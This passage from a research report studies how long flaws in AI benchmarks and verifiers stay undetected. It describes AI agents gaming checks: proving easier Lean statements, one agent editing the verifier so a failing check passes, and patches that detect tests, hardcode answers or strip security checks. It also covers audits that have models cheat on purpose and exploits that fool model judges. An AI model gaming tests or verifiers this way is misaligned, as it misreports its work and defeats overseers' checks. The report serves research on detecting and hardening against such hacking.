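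Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026, about eleven months after the paper that introduced the leaderboard. HAL's maintainers added warnings to the site on 5 October and confirmed the errors two days later. Although the maintainers had responded quickly, the archived numbers were still unchanged in early November. Finding all four errors took a few days of reading public files.

### A project that logged its detection times

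For most benchmark flaws, researchers have to reconstruct the date of introduction or first detection. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives both dates for three shortcuts taken by AI agents. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about what someone can verify by questioning two parties who share quantum entanglement. The agents spent 63 days translating part of its proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

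Lean strictly checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it doesn't check that this statement matches the one in the original paper. At first, the project treated a task as finished when its theorem passed Lean's check, so an agent could finish a hard task by proving an easier statement.

The agents did this in three ways. The paper proves that two expressions for a quantity called a Laplacian are equal, but an agent defined the first expression as the second, which made the equality true by definition. Another task required a measurement close to a given one, and the agent's version allowed a trivial object in an unrelated one-dimensional space. In the third case, a theorem was supposed to construct an object with certain properties, but the agent's version assumed that the object already existed. This assumption first appeared inside a named package and was later written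 out in the theorem itself.

| Shortcut (2026) | Introduced | First logged detection | Detection latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality true by definition | 27 March | 25 April | 29 days |
| Trivial object in an unrelated space | 9 April | 9 April | Under 1 day |
| Assumed object, in a named package | 9 April | 10 May | 31 days |
| Assumed object, written out | 18 April | 18 April | 0 days |

An automated reviewer warned about the trivial object, but the change was merged into the main code anyway. Someone filed an issue 19 minutes later, and the statement was corrected that night. After detection, the false equality took about a week to fix, and the named package took a day.

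These times are probably shorter than those for benchmarks. The project produced 21,651 review comments and reports, many of them automated. Later steps of the proof also needed the real results, so a false result would eventually have obstructed them. By contrast, nothing depends on an agent's solution to a benchmark task once the verifier has accepted it. Lu and colleagues chose these cases because they were well documented, so the cases do not give an average for all the shortcuts in the project.

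Lu and colleagues wrote a scanner that looks for names suggesting an unproved assumption, such as "Package" or "Hypotheses", and ran it on 23 earlier versions of the project's code. The number of flagged statements grew from one on 22 March to 63 on 6 May, then fell to zero on 11 May, the day the scanner began checking proposed changes. A flagged name does not prove that a statement is a shortcut, but the same method could date flaws in any benchmark that keeps its old versions.

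On 20 May an agent changed the verifier itself. One of the project's checks was failing because a proof still contained a placeholder for a missing step. The agent added the placeholder to the list of what the check allows so that the check would pass. An audit detected the edit 14 minutes later, before it could reach the main code.

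## What deliberate searches by AI models find

People found many of the flaws described so far by noticing an odd score or watching a recording. In 2026, several research groups instead instructed language models to cheat and recorded which tasks they succeeded on. Such a search gives a count of hackable tasks, meaning tasks whose verifier accepts at least one wrong solution that a named attacker found.

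### How an attack-based audit works

Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in five steps:

1. A language model, the attacker, receives the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. The prompt labels those lines as the fix that the attacker must not submit.
2. The attacker proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue, and rates its confidence in each.
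3. SWE-bench's own grader runs every patch with a confidence of at least 7 out of 10.
4. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the gold patch, ignoring spaces and comments. If they match, the attacker has solved the task and the patch is not an exploit.
5. For the remaining patches, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the inputs that the issue describes. The script runs on both the gold patch and the attacker's patch. If their results differ on any input, the task counts as hackable.

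The first attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 127 patches, of which 25 passed, on 14 tasks. On three tasks, every passing patch was identical to the gold patch or differed only trivially. Excluding those three tasks left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Counting them would have raised the figure to 28.6%.

Some of the exploits detect that a test is running and behave correctly only then. Others return the exact value the test expects. A milder kind fixes the example in the issue but fails on similar cases.

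### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

Rajan then gave the same prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times, and ran it three more times without showing it the gold patch:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks of 49 | Average share | Share with a difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 11 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28, 29 and 28 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden | 14, 18 and 15 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

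The three runs with the gold patch shown found almost the same number of tasks, but not exactly the same ones. Together they found 35 tasks, 29 of them in at least two runs, and this overlap allows an estimate of how many all three missed.

Hiding the gold patch made the attacker more likely to write it. The gold patch accounted for 28 of the 91 passing patches when hidden and 6 of 141 when shown. The shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct fix, and the attacker may also have remembered some fixes from its training data.

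A policy in training does not have access to the gold patch, so the 32.0% figure better matches training conditions, although a policy usually gets many more than three attempts. The last column is stricter, because a patch that differs from the gold patch only on inputs not described in the issue may be a valid alternative. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches to confirm they were wrong.

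Weak tests probably raise models' scores on SWE-bench, but modestly. Across 134 public submissions, models passed the 28 tasks from the first Sonnet 5.5 run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap reflects which tasks a model can pass by any means, because all 28 were among the 32 tasks on which the attacker had passed the tests at all, and those 32 show a gap of 27.1 points. But the 29 tasks found in at least two runs did stand out from other passable tasks. Random sets of passable tasks produced a gap as large as theirs in only 1.4% of draws.

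### Wrong fixes in training data

An attacker told to cheat shows which cheats a verifier lets through. To see what agents get past a verifier when they haven't been told to cheat, Rajan examined 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) from the SWE-smith project. Researchers had selected these trajectories because their patches passed the tests, then used them to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, so the tests acted as the reward.

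Rajan ran the comparison script on one patch per task in 12 code repositories, leaving out patches identical to the known fix. For the 873 patches with a clear result:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the fix on some input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the 169. It considered 91 harmless, for instance because only the order of the results differed, and 18 unclear.

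One of the wrong patches removed two security checks from a login service. Another checked for the random numbers that the test would use and looked up the answers in a table. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the official fix did.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the 169 patches without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first had marked wrong, and marked 32 more as wrong. The rate is 6.4% counting only patches both marked wrong, and 10.5% counting patches either marked wrong. A third reviewer agreed with the first on 90% of a random sample of 40.

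All three reviewers were Claude models, a Claude model also wrote the comparison scripts, and no person labelled any of the cases. The reviewers may share blind spots and could agree on a wrong label, as ImageNet's crowd workers did when they misidentified animals.

The same method found that 5.4% of accepted attempts (26 of 485) were wrong in R2E-Gym, another public training set, and 2.3% (9 of 384) in a set that NVIDIA released in October 2026. Rajan considers the NVIDIA figure a lower bound because the review skipped some suspicious cases. These figures are shares of accepted attempts, while the attack results are shares of tasks, so a benchmark can be hackable on half its tasks while few ordinary passes are wrong. Even a small share of wrong passes matters in training because the model learns from every wrong fix that the tests let through.

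### Attacks on whole benchmarks

Rajan's attackers exploited weak tests one task at a time, but a flaw in the scoring system can affect every task at once. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool for finding such flaws. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how the grader handles data from the system under test, search for known classes of flaw, and build an exploit that runs through the benchmark's official entry point. The agent reads the grader's code to design the exploit, but the exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

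The search uses eight classes of flaw:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader executes material that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in an answer sways a model acting as judge |
| Weak string matching | Keywords earn credit without a correct answer |
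| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it does not need |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, desktop software and command-line work. Its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to work on all of them.

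Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Gaps in evaluation logic were common but usually affected few tasks, while isolation failures were rarer but often made a whole benchmark exploitable. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how much reward a policy could gain from them.

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The original exploits then rarely worked, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The researchers then ran three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks with the sounder designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro). The share fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack's own exploits had guided those repairs, so a different attacker might still find others.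 In several of the other benchmarks, the agent and the grader run in the same place, and patches to the code cannot separate them.

### Repeated attack and repair on terminal tasks

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) attacked 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections. Three models received each task's instructions and a prompt to look for shortcuts, but could not read the verifier. They passed 4,848 times, and a judge model classified 75% of the passes as hacks. The hacks occurred in 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false positives.

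Many tasks had several independent shortcuts. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display. Some attempts faked the required software packages, others the running process, and others the program that reports the screen's settings. Blocking one of these shortcuts leaves the other two open.

Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated the search after every repair. A "hacker" model looks for an exploit, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block it, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly to check that correct work still passes. On 77 tasks, a loop run by the small model Gemini 3 Flash cut the success rate of a stronger attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, so some repairs made the verifier reject correct work.

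The effect was extreme on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips. To save money, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution. Successful attacks fell to zero, but the final verifier also rejected every honest solution from both models used to test it. The repairs had blocked a standard way of submitting code that the reference solution did not use. Relaxing two of the rules let at least 92% of honest solutions pass without reopening the exploits.

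Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* by moving the verifier to a separate workspace and then checking every repair against known correct solutions. On 102 tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate per attack fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while its honest pass rate dropped by only two points. But when Opus 5 could read the repaired verifier's code, it still succeeded in 63.1% of its attacks. Many flaws had survived the repairs and only become harder to find without the code.

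### Why a policy finds some flaws sooner than others

The attackers in these audits were told to cheat, but a policy in training is not. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a flaw's discoverability, which is how soon a policy finds it, from its exploitability, which is how quickly the policy then increases its use of the flaw.

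The test environment CHERRL uses one model judge to score answers and another to add a bonus for an irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. For each feature, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model once on general instructions and once on health questions. Hacking began in six of the eight runs.

They suspected that a policy discovers a feature sooner if the feature tends to accompany good answers, because the reward for good work then reinforces both. They measured this in the first 60 training steps, before any hacking, with an odds ratio:

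OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

B means that an answer has the feature, and T means that it succeeds at the task. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
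| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

In both sets of tasks, hacking appeared earlier in runs with a higher ratio. The comparison includes only six runs and leaves out the two without hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewarded features were too rare in those two runs for the policy to find them in time.

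Features that were harder to produce were harder to exploit. Most features spread quickly once the policy found them, but the layout spread slowly. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reduced discovery to a product. Suppose a policy writes N answers per training step, a share p of them contain a certain trick, and the judge accepts the trick with probability f. The expected number of rewarded tricks per step is then

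N × p × f.

Lyu and colleagues planted 14 tricks, such as answering with a single bracket, at different rates in a small model and trained it on mathematics with several judges. Hacking occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the trick with the highest product of two rates: how often the trick appeared and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of them and is accepted 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. The acceptance rate alone predicted which trick would be exploited first in only 6 runs. Doubling the product roughly halved the time before hacking began.

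The tricks had to be planted because the original model used one in only 19 of 174,760 answers. When they were not planted, no hacking appeared within 300 steps.

All the hacking in these experiments occurred on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, so a reward counts for more when most of the other answers fail. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer has the weight

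√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with two known loopholes. Models that cheated more often at the start did not always become habitual cheats sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs with the same settings. A flaw can therefore go unexploited in one run and be exploited habitually in the next, even with the same verifier.

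EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to forecast exploits while they were still too rare to observe directly. Its researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of cheating in programming tasks and saved copies during training. They gave each copy the opening words of a line of reasoning that tends to lead to cheating and let it continue. They then used a technique called importance sampling, weighting each exploit by how likely the copy was to write those opening words on its own.

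The early estimates were far too low. The first saved copy was estimated to cheat 3 times in a billion attempts, but it cheated about 3 times in 10,000. The trend in the estimates was more useful, and it distinguished all six cases where cheating later became common from the ten where it did not. This was an easy test because eight of those ten came from models that had not trained on cheating. The experiment also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

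The estimates were too low because the early exploits mostly looked accidental. In the third saved copy, 62.5% of the exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the model's reasoning. By the fifth copy, this share had fallen to 16.7%. A search of the training logs for stated intentions would have missed most of the first exploits. Four of the more complicated kinds of exploit did not appear until the fourth copy.

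### Errors by model judges and model-written repairs

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to fool. The judges that Lyu and colleagues measured were 93% to 99% accurate on the policy's own answers, but one accepted a single bracket as a correct answer to 63% of the problems. That judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the older model in only one.

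Repairs by language models are also unreliable. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected correct work. Some contained simple programming errors, and one required the opposite of what the function's documentation describes.

A judge model then classified each test by whether it blocked its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the positive verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. In one configuration, the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks by the judge's verdicts, but running the code confirmed only one. Discarding every test that failed on the gold patch raised the judge's accuracy on these verdicts to 26 out of 42.

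Repairs worked better when the final decision was based on running the code. A second search of the SWE-smith data raised the number of wrong fixes found to 324. For 290 of them, Rajan's program produced a test that the known fix passes and the wrong fix fails.

The rule for confirming an error can change the result more than the choice of attacker. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for 4,487 passing attempts from five coding benchmarks. They rejected an attempt if it failed a new test, the reference solution passed that test, and a reviewing model agreed that the task required the tested behaviour. Under this rule, they rejected 34.4% of the attempts overall and 43.5% of those on the DeepSWE benchmark.

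Rajan confirmed errors in only 0.9% of passing DeepSWE patches (12 of 1,344). Of the 1,344, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two model reviewers both called 47 of those wrong, and a stricter review kept 12. The two audits covered different attempts, but since 40% is close to 43.5%, most of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% probably comes from how each audit decided whether a difference was an error. Yao and colleagues also tried a method that saves work by reusing tests across attempts, but the full audit agreed with only 49% of its rejections.

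### Different flaw rates for the same verifier

Four searches of SWE-bench Verified produced very different figures:

| Search | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan, Sonnet 4 | Tasks that accept a wrong patch | 22.4% of 49 |
| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 | Tasks that accept a wrong patch | 57.8% of 49 |
| Wang and colleagues, BenchJack | Tasks passed by an exploit of the scoring system | Nearly all of 500 |
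| Yao and colleagues | Ordinary passing attempts that violate the task | 7.6% of 805 |

A flaw rate depends on both the verifier and the model searching it for flaws. To interpret the rate, a reader needs to know which model attacked the verifier, what it could read, how many attempts it had and who confirmed the exploits. A low rate may mean only that the search was weak or misdirected.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce scientific results, Rajan gave an attacking agent up to an hour per task, and it fooled none of 61 graders. Rajan then corrupted correct outputs in simple ways that need no language model, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and 5 of 40 graders accepted the clearly wrong results.

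Even the same attacks can yield different rates. Zhong and colleagues reported in June 2026 that 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were hackable, and in October Zeng and colleagues put the number at 47. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks across all their tasks, so the increase probably reflects a different way of assigning hacks to tasks rather than progress by attackers.

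## Estimating survival times from the dated cases

Estimating how long flaws last under ordinary use requires dates, because an audit by an attacking model counts only the flaws that one searcher can find today. For 25 of the flaws described so far, the record gives the dates of introduction and first report, or at least limits on them.

Each row below is one mechanism, so ImageNet's thousands of wrong labels count once. The table omits flaws that designers caught before release, such as the regenerating shields in StarCraft, and flaws with no usable start date, such as the maze walls that MuJoCo's ant could pass through. The only new date comes from *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which Rajan cites among the papers showing that fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests often behave differently from the gold patch. "Up to" marks a latency that may be shorter, usually because an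 earlier report may exist.

| Flaw | Introduced | First known report | Years between | Repair | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: one label for several objects | 2012 | 2014 | 2 | New labels, 2020 | Designers described it |
| ImageNet: wrong labels | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | New labels, 2020 | Experts checked bird pictures |
| ImageNet: validation pictures also in training set | 2012 | 2017 | 5 | None known | Comparing the two sets |
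| ImageNet: classifiers learn which correct label is stored | 2012 | 2020 | 8 | New labels, 2020 | Re-labelling |
| ImageNet: watermark on cartons | 2012 | December 2019 | 7–8 | None known | Analysing what drove decisions |
| ImageNet: one building fills "planetarium" | 2012 | December 2024 | 12 | None known | Inspecting pictures |
| SNLI: answers guessable from one sentence | 2015 | March 2018 | 2.5 | None known | Deleting the other sentence |
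| Atari: refusing to serve in Tennis | 2012 | 2012 | 0 | Partial, 2012 | Designers' own tests |
| Atari: predictable games | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | 2017 | Program built to exploit it |
| Atari: enemy deaths in Q\*bert | 2012 | 2017 or 2018 | 5–5.6 | None known | Watching an agent |
| Atari: blinking cubes in Q\*bert | 2012 | 2017 or 2018 | 5–5.6 | None known | Watching an agent |
| Atari: monkeys in Kangaroo | 2012 | By January 2024 | Up to 11.5 | Altered game, 2025 | Studying agents with readable rules |
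| Atari: opponent's paddle in Pong | 2012 | January 2024 | 11.5 | Altered game, 2024 | Reading an agent's decision tree |
| MuJoCo: unequal feet in Walker2d | 2016–2018 | By October 2024 | Up to 8 | October 2024 | User report |
| MuJoCo: bonus on the step of a fall | 2016 or later | By October 2024 | Up to 8 | October 2024 | Unknown |
| MuJoCo: contact forces always zero | Early 2019 | June 2019 | 0.3 | October 2024 | User printed the values |
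| NetHack: killing monsters for score | 2020 | 2021 | 1 | None known | Competition entries |
| NetHack: hallucinated Oracle | 2020 | September 2023 | 3.2 | None known | Watching games |
| StarCraft: fixed series of commands | 2019 | December 2022 | 3–4 | December 2022 | Policies that could not see the battle |
| SWE-bench: tests reject correct fixes | October 2023 | By August 2024 | Up to 0.8 | August 2024 | Developers reviewed tasks |
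| SWE-bench: tests accept wrong fixes | October 2023 | By end of 2024 | Up to 1.2 | Partial | Comparing fixes with the gold patch |
| SWE-bench: later commits readable | October 2023 or August 2024 | September 2025 | 1.1–1.9 | Soon after | User report |
| SWE-bench Verified: unfair tests | August 2024 | By February 2026 | Up to 1.5 | None | Engineers reviewed tasks that models failed |
| SWE-Bench Pro: flawed tasks | September 2025 | By July 2026 | Up to 0.8 | October 2026 | Audit by AI agents and engineers |
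| HAL leaderboard: grading errors | October 2025 | September 2026 | 0.9 | Warnings only | Recomputing published results |

The median latency is 3 years, using the longer figure where a case has a range. The middle half of the cases fall between about 1 and 7.5 years, and the shortest and longest latencies are 0 and 12 years. Three of the longest latencies (Kangaroo, Walker2d's feet and the fall bonus) are only upper limits. If people had reported all three within months, the median would be 2 years. Adding the four shortcuts from the Lean project, where reviewers caught everything within 31 days, would instead lower the median from 3 years to 2.5.

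The table includes only flaws that someone found and wrote about, so it isn't a random sample. A memorable story like Q\*bert's is also easier to come across than a report of a wrong friction value. The median therefore describes reported flaws, which may differ greatly from flaws in general.

The 19 flaws that entered their environments by 2020 have a median latency of 5 years, and the six that entered later have a median of about 1. Reviewers may have become faster, especially with AI models to help them, but the gap could also arise because they have had less time to find the later flaws. SWE-bench, the oldest of the later benchmarks, was only about three years old in December 2026, so a flaw in it that takes ten years to find cannot be in the table yet.

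The repair column has a milder problem. Nine of the flaws have no recorded repair, so their waits for one have lasted at least until now. Standard statistical methods can use these unfinished waits, which are called right-censored, but they have much less information when a flaw is missing from the table entirely.

A recorded repair may also not be the last. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 26 security fixes in the Linux kernel that failed to solve the problem or created a new one. Developers corrected most of them after 50 to 200 days, but one mistyped variable name went unnoticed for 1,564 days. Similarly, researchers tried random idle frames to make games in the Atari benchmark less predictable before they found that sticky actions worked.

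### Survival, hazard and right truncation

The survival function S(t) is the share of flaws that nobody has reported t years after their introduction. The hazard rate is the speed at which people find the flaws that are still hidden:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t).

If 100 flaws are hidden at the start of a year and people find five of them during it, the hazard is about 0.05 a year. In the simplest model the hazard is a constant, λ, and then

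S(t) = exp(−λt).

In this model, flaws go undetected for an average of 1/λ years. With λ = 0.05, the average is 20 years, and half of the flaws are found within about 14 years.

Now suppose the environment is 12 years old. The share found so far is 1 − exp(−0.05 × 12), or 45%. Someone who averages the latencies of these known flaws will not get 20 years, because no known latency can exceed 12. For an environment of age τ, the average is

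1/λ − τS(τ) / (1 − S(τ)) = 20 − 12 × 0.549 / 0.451 = 5.4 years.

The record makes discovery look almost four times as fast as it is. Worse, the average barely responds to the hazard once the hazard is low:

| Hazard per year | True mean latency | Found after 12 years | Mean latency of the found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 years | 91% | 3.8 years |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 70% | 4.8 years |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 45% | 5.4 years |
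| 0.01 | 100 years | 11% | 5.9 years |

Between the last two rows, the true mean grows by 80 years, while the observed mean grows by about six months. As the hazard approaches zero, the few discoveries spread evenly over the 12 years, so their mean approaches 6 years.

This problem, called right truncation, is familiar in medicine. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of measuring the time from first symptoms to death using only patients who have already died. Early in an epidemic, such a sample consists mostly of patients who died quickly.

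Drug safety is a closer parallel because it also depends on people sending in reports. In *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014) pointed out that a patient whose side effect will appear next year is absent from this year's database. They also noted that nobody in their field had yet used the methods that account for these missing patients.

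The usual correction compares each latency only with those that could have entered the record. It divides the probability density of a latency t by the probability of any find within τ years,

λ exp(−λt) / (1 − exp(−λτ)),

and chooses the λ that makes the observed latencies most likely. With a constant hazard this amounts to finding the λ whose predicted mean matches the observed one.

The 12 ImageNet and Atari flaws can serve as a test case because they all date from 2012, so people have had about 14.4 years to find them. Their mean latency is 6.2 years. The best-fitting hazard is 0.057 a year, which implies that people have found 56% of such flaws.

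That percentage is almost useless, however, because with only 12 cases, chance alone could move the mean by about 2.3 years in either direction. A mean of 3.9 years would put the share found at 96%. A mean of 8.5 years would exceed the 7.2-year limit that a constant hazard can produce in this period, so the data cannot rule out a hazard of almost zero. The dates are therefore compatible with people having found nearly all of the two benchmarks' flaws or hardly any. Even this margin is too narrow, because the cases are not independent. One paper reported both Q\*bert bugs, and another reported the Pong and Kangaroo shortcuts.

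### Why the hazard falls, and when it rises

A constant hazard would mean that a flaw hidden for ten years is as likely to be found next year as a new flaw. That holds only if all flaws are equally hard to find. The designers of the Atari benchmark noticed the problem with Tennis in their own tests, but nobody saw what Pong agents were doing until someone built an agent with readable rules.

Suppose half of the flaws are easy to find, with a hazard of 1 a year, and half are hard, with a hazard of 0.02 a year. At release the average hazard is 0.51. After three years, 95% of the easy flaws have been found, nearly all the remaining flaws are hard, and the average hazard is 0.07. After six years it is 0.023. The average falls because the easy flaws are found sooner, even though each flaw's own hazard stays the same.

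The same thing happens with any mixture of constant hazards. Differentiating the average hazard gives

h′(t) = −(variance of λ among the flaws still hidden),

and a variance is never negative, so the average can only fall or stay level. It falls fastest while easy and hard flaws are both still plentiful.

Extrapolating from a benchmark's early years can therefore badly underestimate how many flaws remain. In this example, projecting the starting hazard of 0.51 forward gives 5% of the flaws left after six years, but 44% would actually remain. The issue tracker would be quiet in either case.

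The argument depends on the searchers staying the same. If they improve, the hazard can jump, even for flaws that generations of searchers missed. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The flaw must have entered the code around 1999, so it was present for most of the period over which Ozment and Schechter counted OpenBSD's vulnerabilities.

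The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In 2022, Alexopoulos and colleagues put the average lifetime of FFmpeg's vulnerabilities at 1,092 days. This flaw was already about 12 years old by then, but truncation kept it out of the average because it had not yet been found.

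### How long software faults last

Most benchmark flaws have only a rough start date, but version control often shows which change introduced a software fault, so researchers can date thousands of them. According to the literature review in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), many researchers have applied survival analysis to such data, and a study of Android found that more severe vulnerabilities lasted longer.

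The closest analogue to a faulty verifier is a compiler that accepts programs it should reject. The Rust compiler checks every program for certain kinds of error, and users treat a pass as a guarantee. Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, studied 30 reports of programs that passed this check but that the reporter thought should have failed. They ran old releases of the compiler on each program to see when the fault first appeared.

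The median time from introduction to discovery was 1,079 days, and the longest was 3,552. For the 18 faults that developers had fixed, the repair took a median of 345 more days. Eleven of the 30 faults could lead to memory errors, which Rust is designed to prevent. Sim and colleagues explain the delays by the unusual combinations of language features that trigger the faults and by the lack of any visible failure when the compiler accepts a bad program. Existing testing tools did not help because they had no independent way to tell whether the compiler should have accepted a program. Similarly, when a weak test suite in a coding benchmark accepts a bad solution, nothing visibly fails and there is no independent check on the result.

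Larger collections measure the time to the fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated it for 5,436 vulnerabilities. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, got about 124,000 usable pairs of dates from notes in which Linux developers name the change that caused a bug.

| Collection | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 benchmark flaws, to first report | 3.0 years | 4.3 years | 12 years |
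| 30 Rust compiler faults, to first report | 3.0 years | 3.5 years | 9.7 years |
| 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 projects, to fix | 3.0 years | 4.1 years | Not stated |
| About 124,000 Linux kernel bugs, to fix | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 20.7 years |

The first three rows are very close, but the similarity deserves little weight because each figure depends on how old the code was when the researchers looked. Rust's first stable release, for example, was only in 2015. The kernel's lower median comes from a collection of all kinds of bugs, many of which cause visible trouble soon after they are introduced.

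Qu's figures by year of introduction show how strong the truncation can be:

| Bug introduced in | Mean lifetime | Fixed within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 years | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 years | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 years | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 years | 69% |

The kernel's developers appear to have become 12 times as fast at finding bugs in 12 years, but Qu warns that a bug from 2022 cannot have a ten-year lifetime yet. Qu prefers the last column, which seems to show real progress, and better testing tools did arrive during this period. But that column is also a share of the bugs already fixed, so the 2022 figure will fall as people find the slower bugs from that year. The 0% for 2010 is suspicious as well. Only about 28% of the kernel's fixes carry the note that makes a bug traceable, and developers may have used it so rarely in 2010 and 2011 that none of the quick fixes can be traced.

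Choosing bugs by the year they were fixed biases the estimate in a different way. In an early version that covered only recent fixes, mostly from 2025, Qu found a mean lifetime of 2.8 years. With the full history the mean fell to 2.1 years, because the 2025 fixes had included a backlog of very old bugs. A list of benchmark flaws from recent papers would contain the same kind of backlog.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. They considered two explanations: developers might be introducing fewer new flaws while working through the old ones, or they might be introducing flaws as fast as ever while the code ages. They thought the second more likely because the shape of the lifetime distribution had not changed. Long lifetimes can also appear only once a project is old enough, so the average would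 rise as a project ages even if nothing else changed.

The studies differ a little on whether the hazard falls. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that a constant hazard described lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of their data. Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, looked at ordinary faults in 16 Java and Python projects. Developers fixed many on the same day, but others lasted months or years, and the constant-hazard curve predicted too few of these long-lived faults. The study's start dates are too late, because the researchers could date a fault only from the oldest version in which they could reproduce it.

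### Forecasting what is still hidden

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, also estimated how many bugs remained. They took snapshots of 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs already present that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then fitted three curves to the timing of the fixes in the 17 projects with enough data, using the correction for truncation described above.

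The researchers measured exposure in bug-fixing changes instead of days because maintainers are busier in some months than in others. The monthly total varied by a factor of two, and if time were counted in days, a quiet month would look as if the bugs were running out.

The exponential curve assumes a constant hazard. Under the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp[−(t/b)ᵃ], the hazard falls over time when a is below 1. The best fit was a = 0.926, which implies a slight decline. The lognormal curve has a much longer tail.

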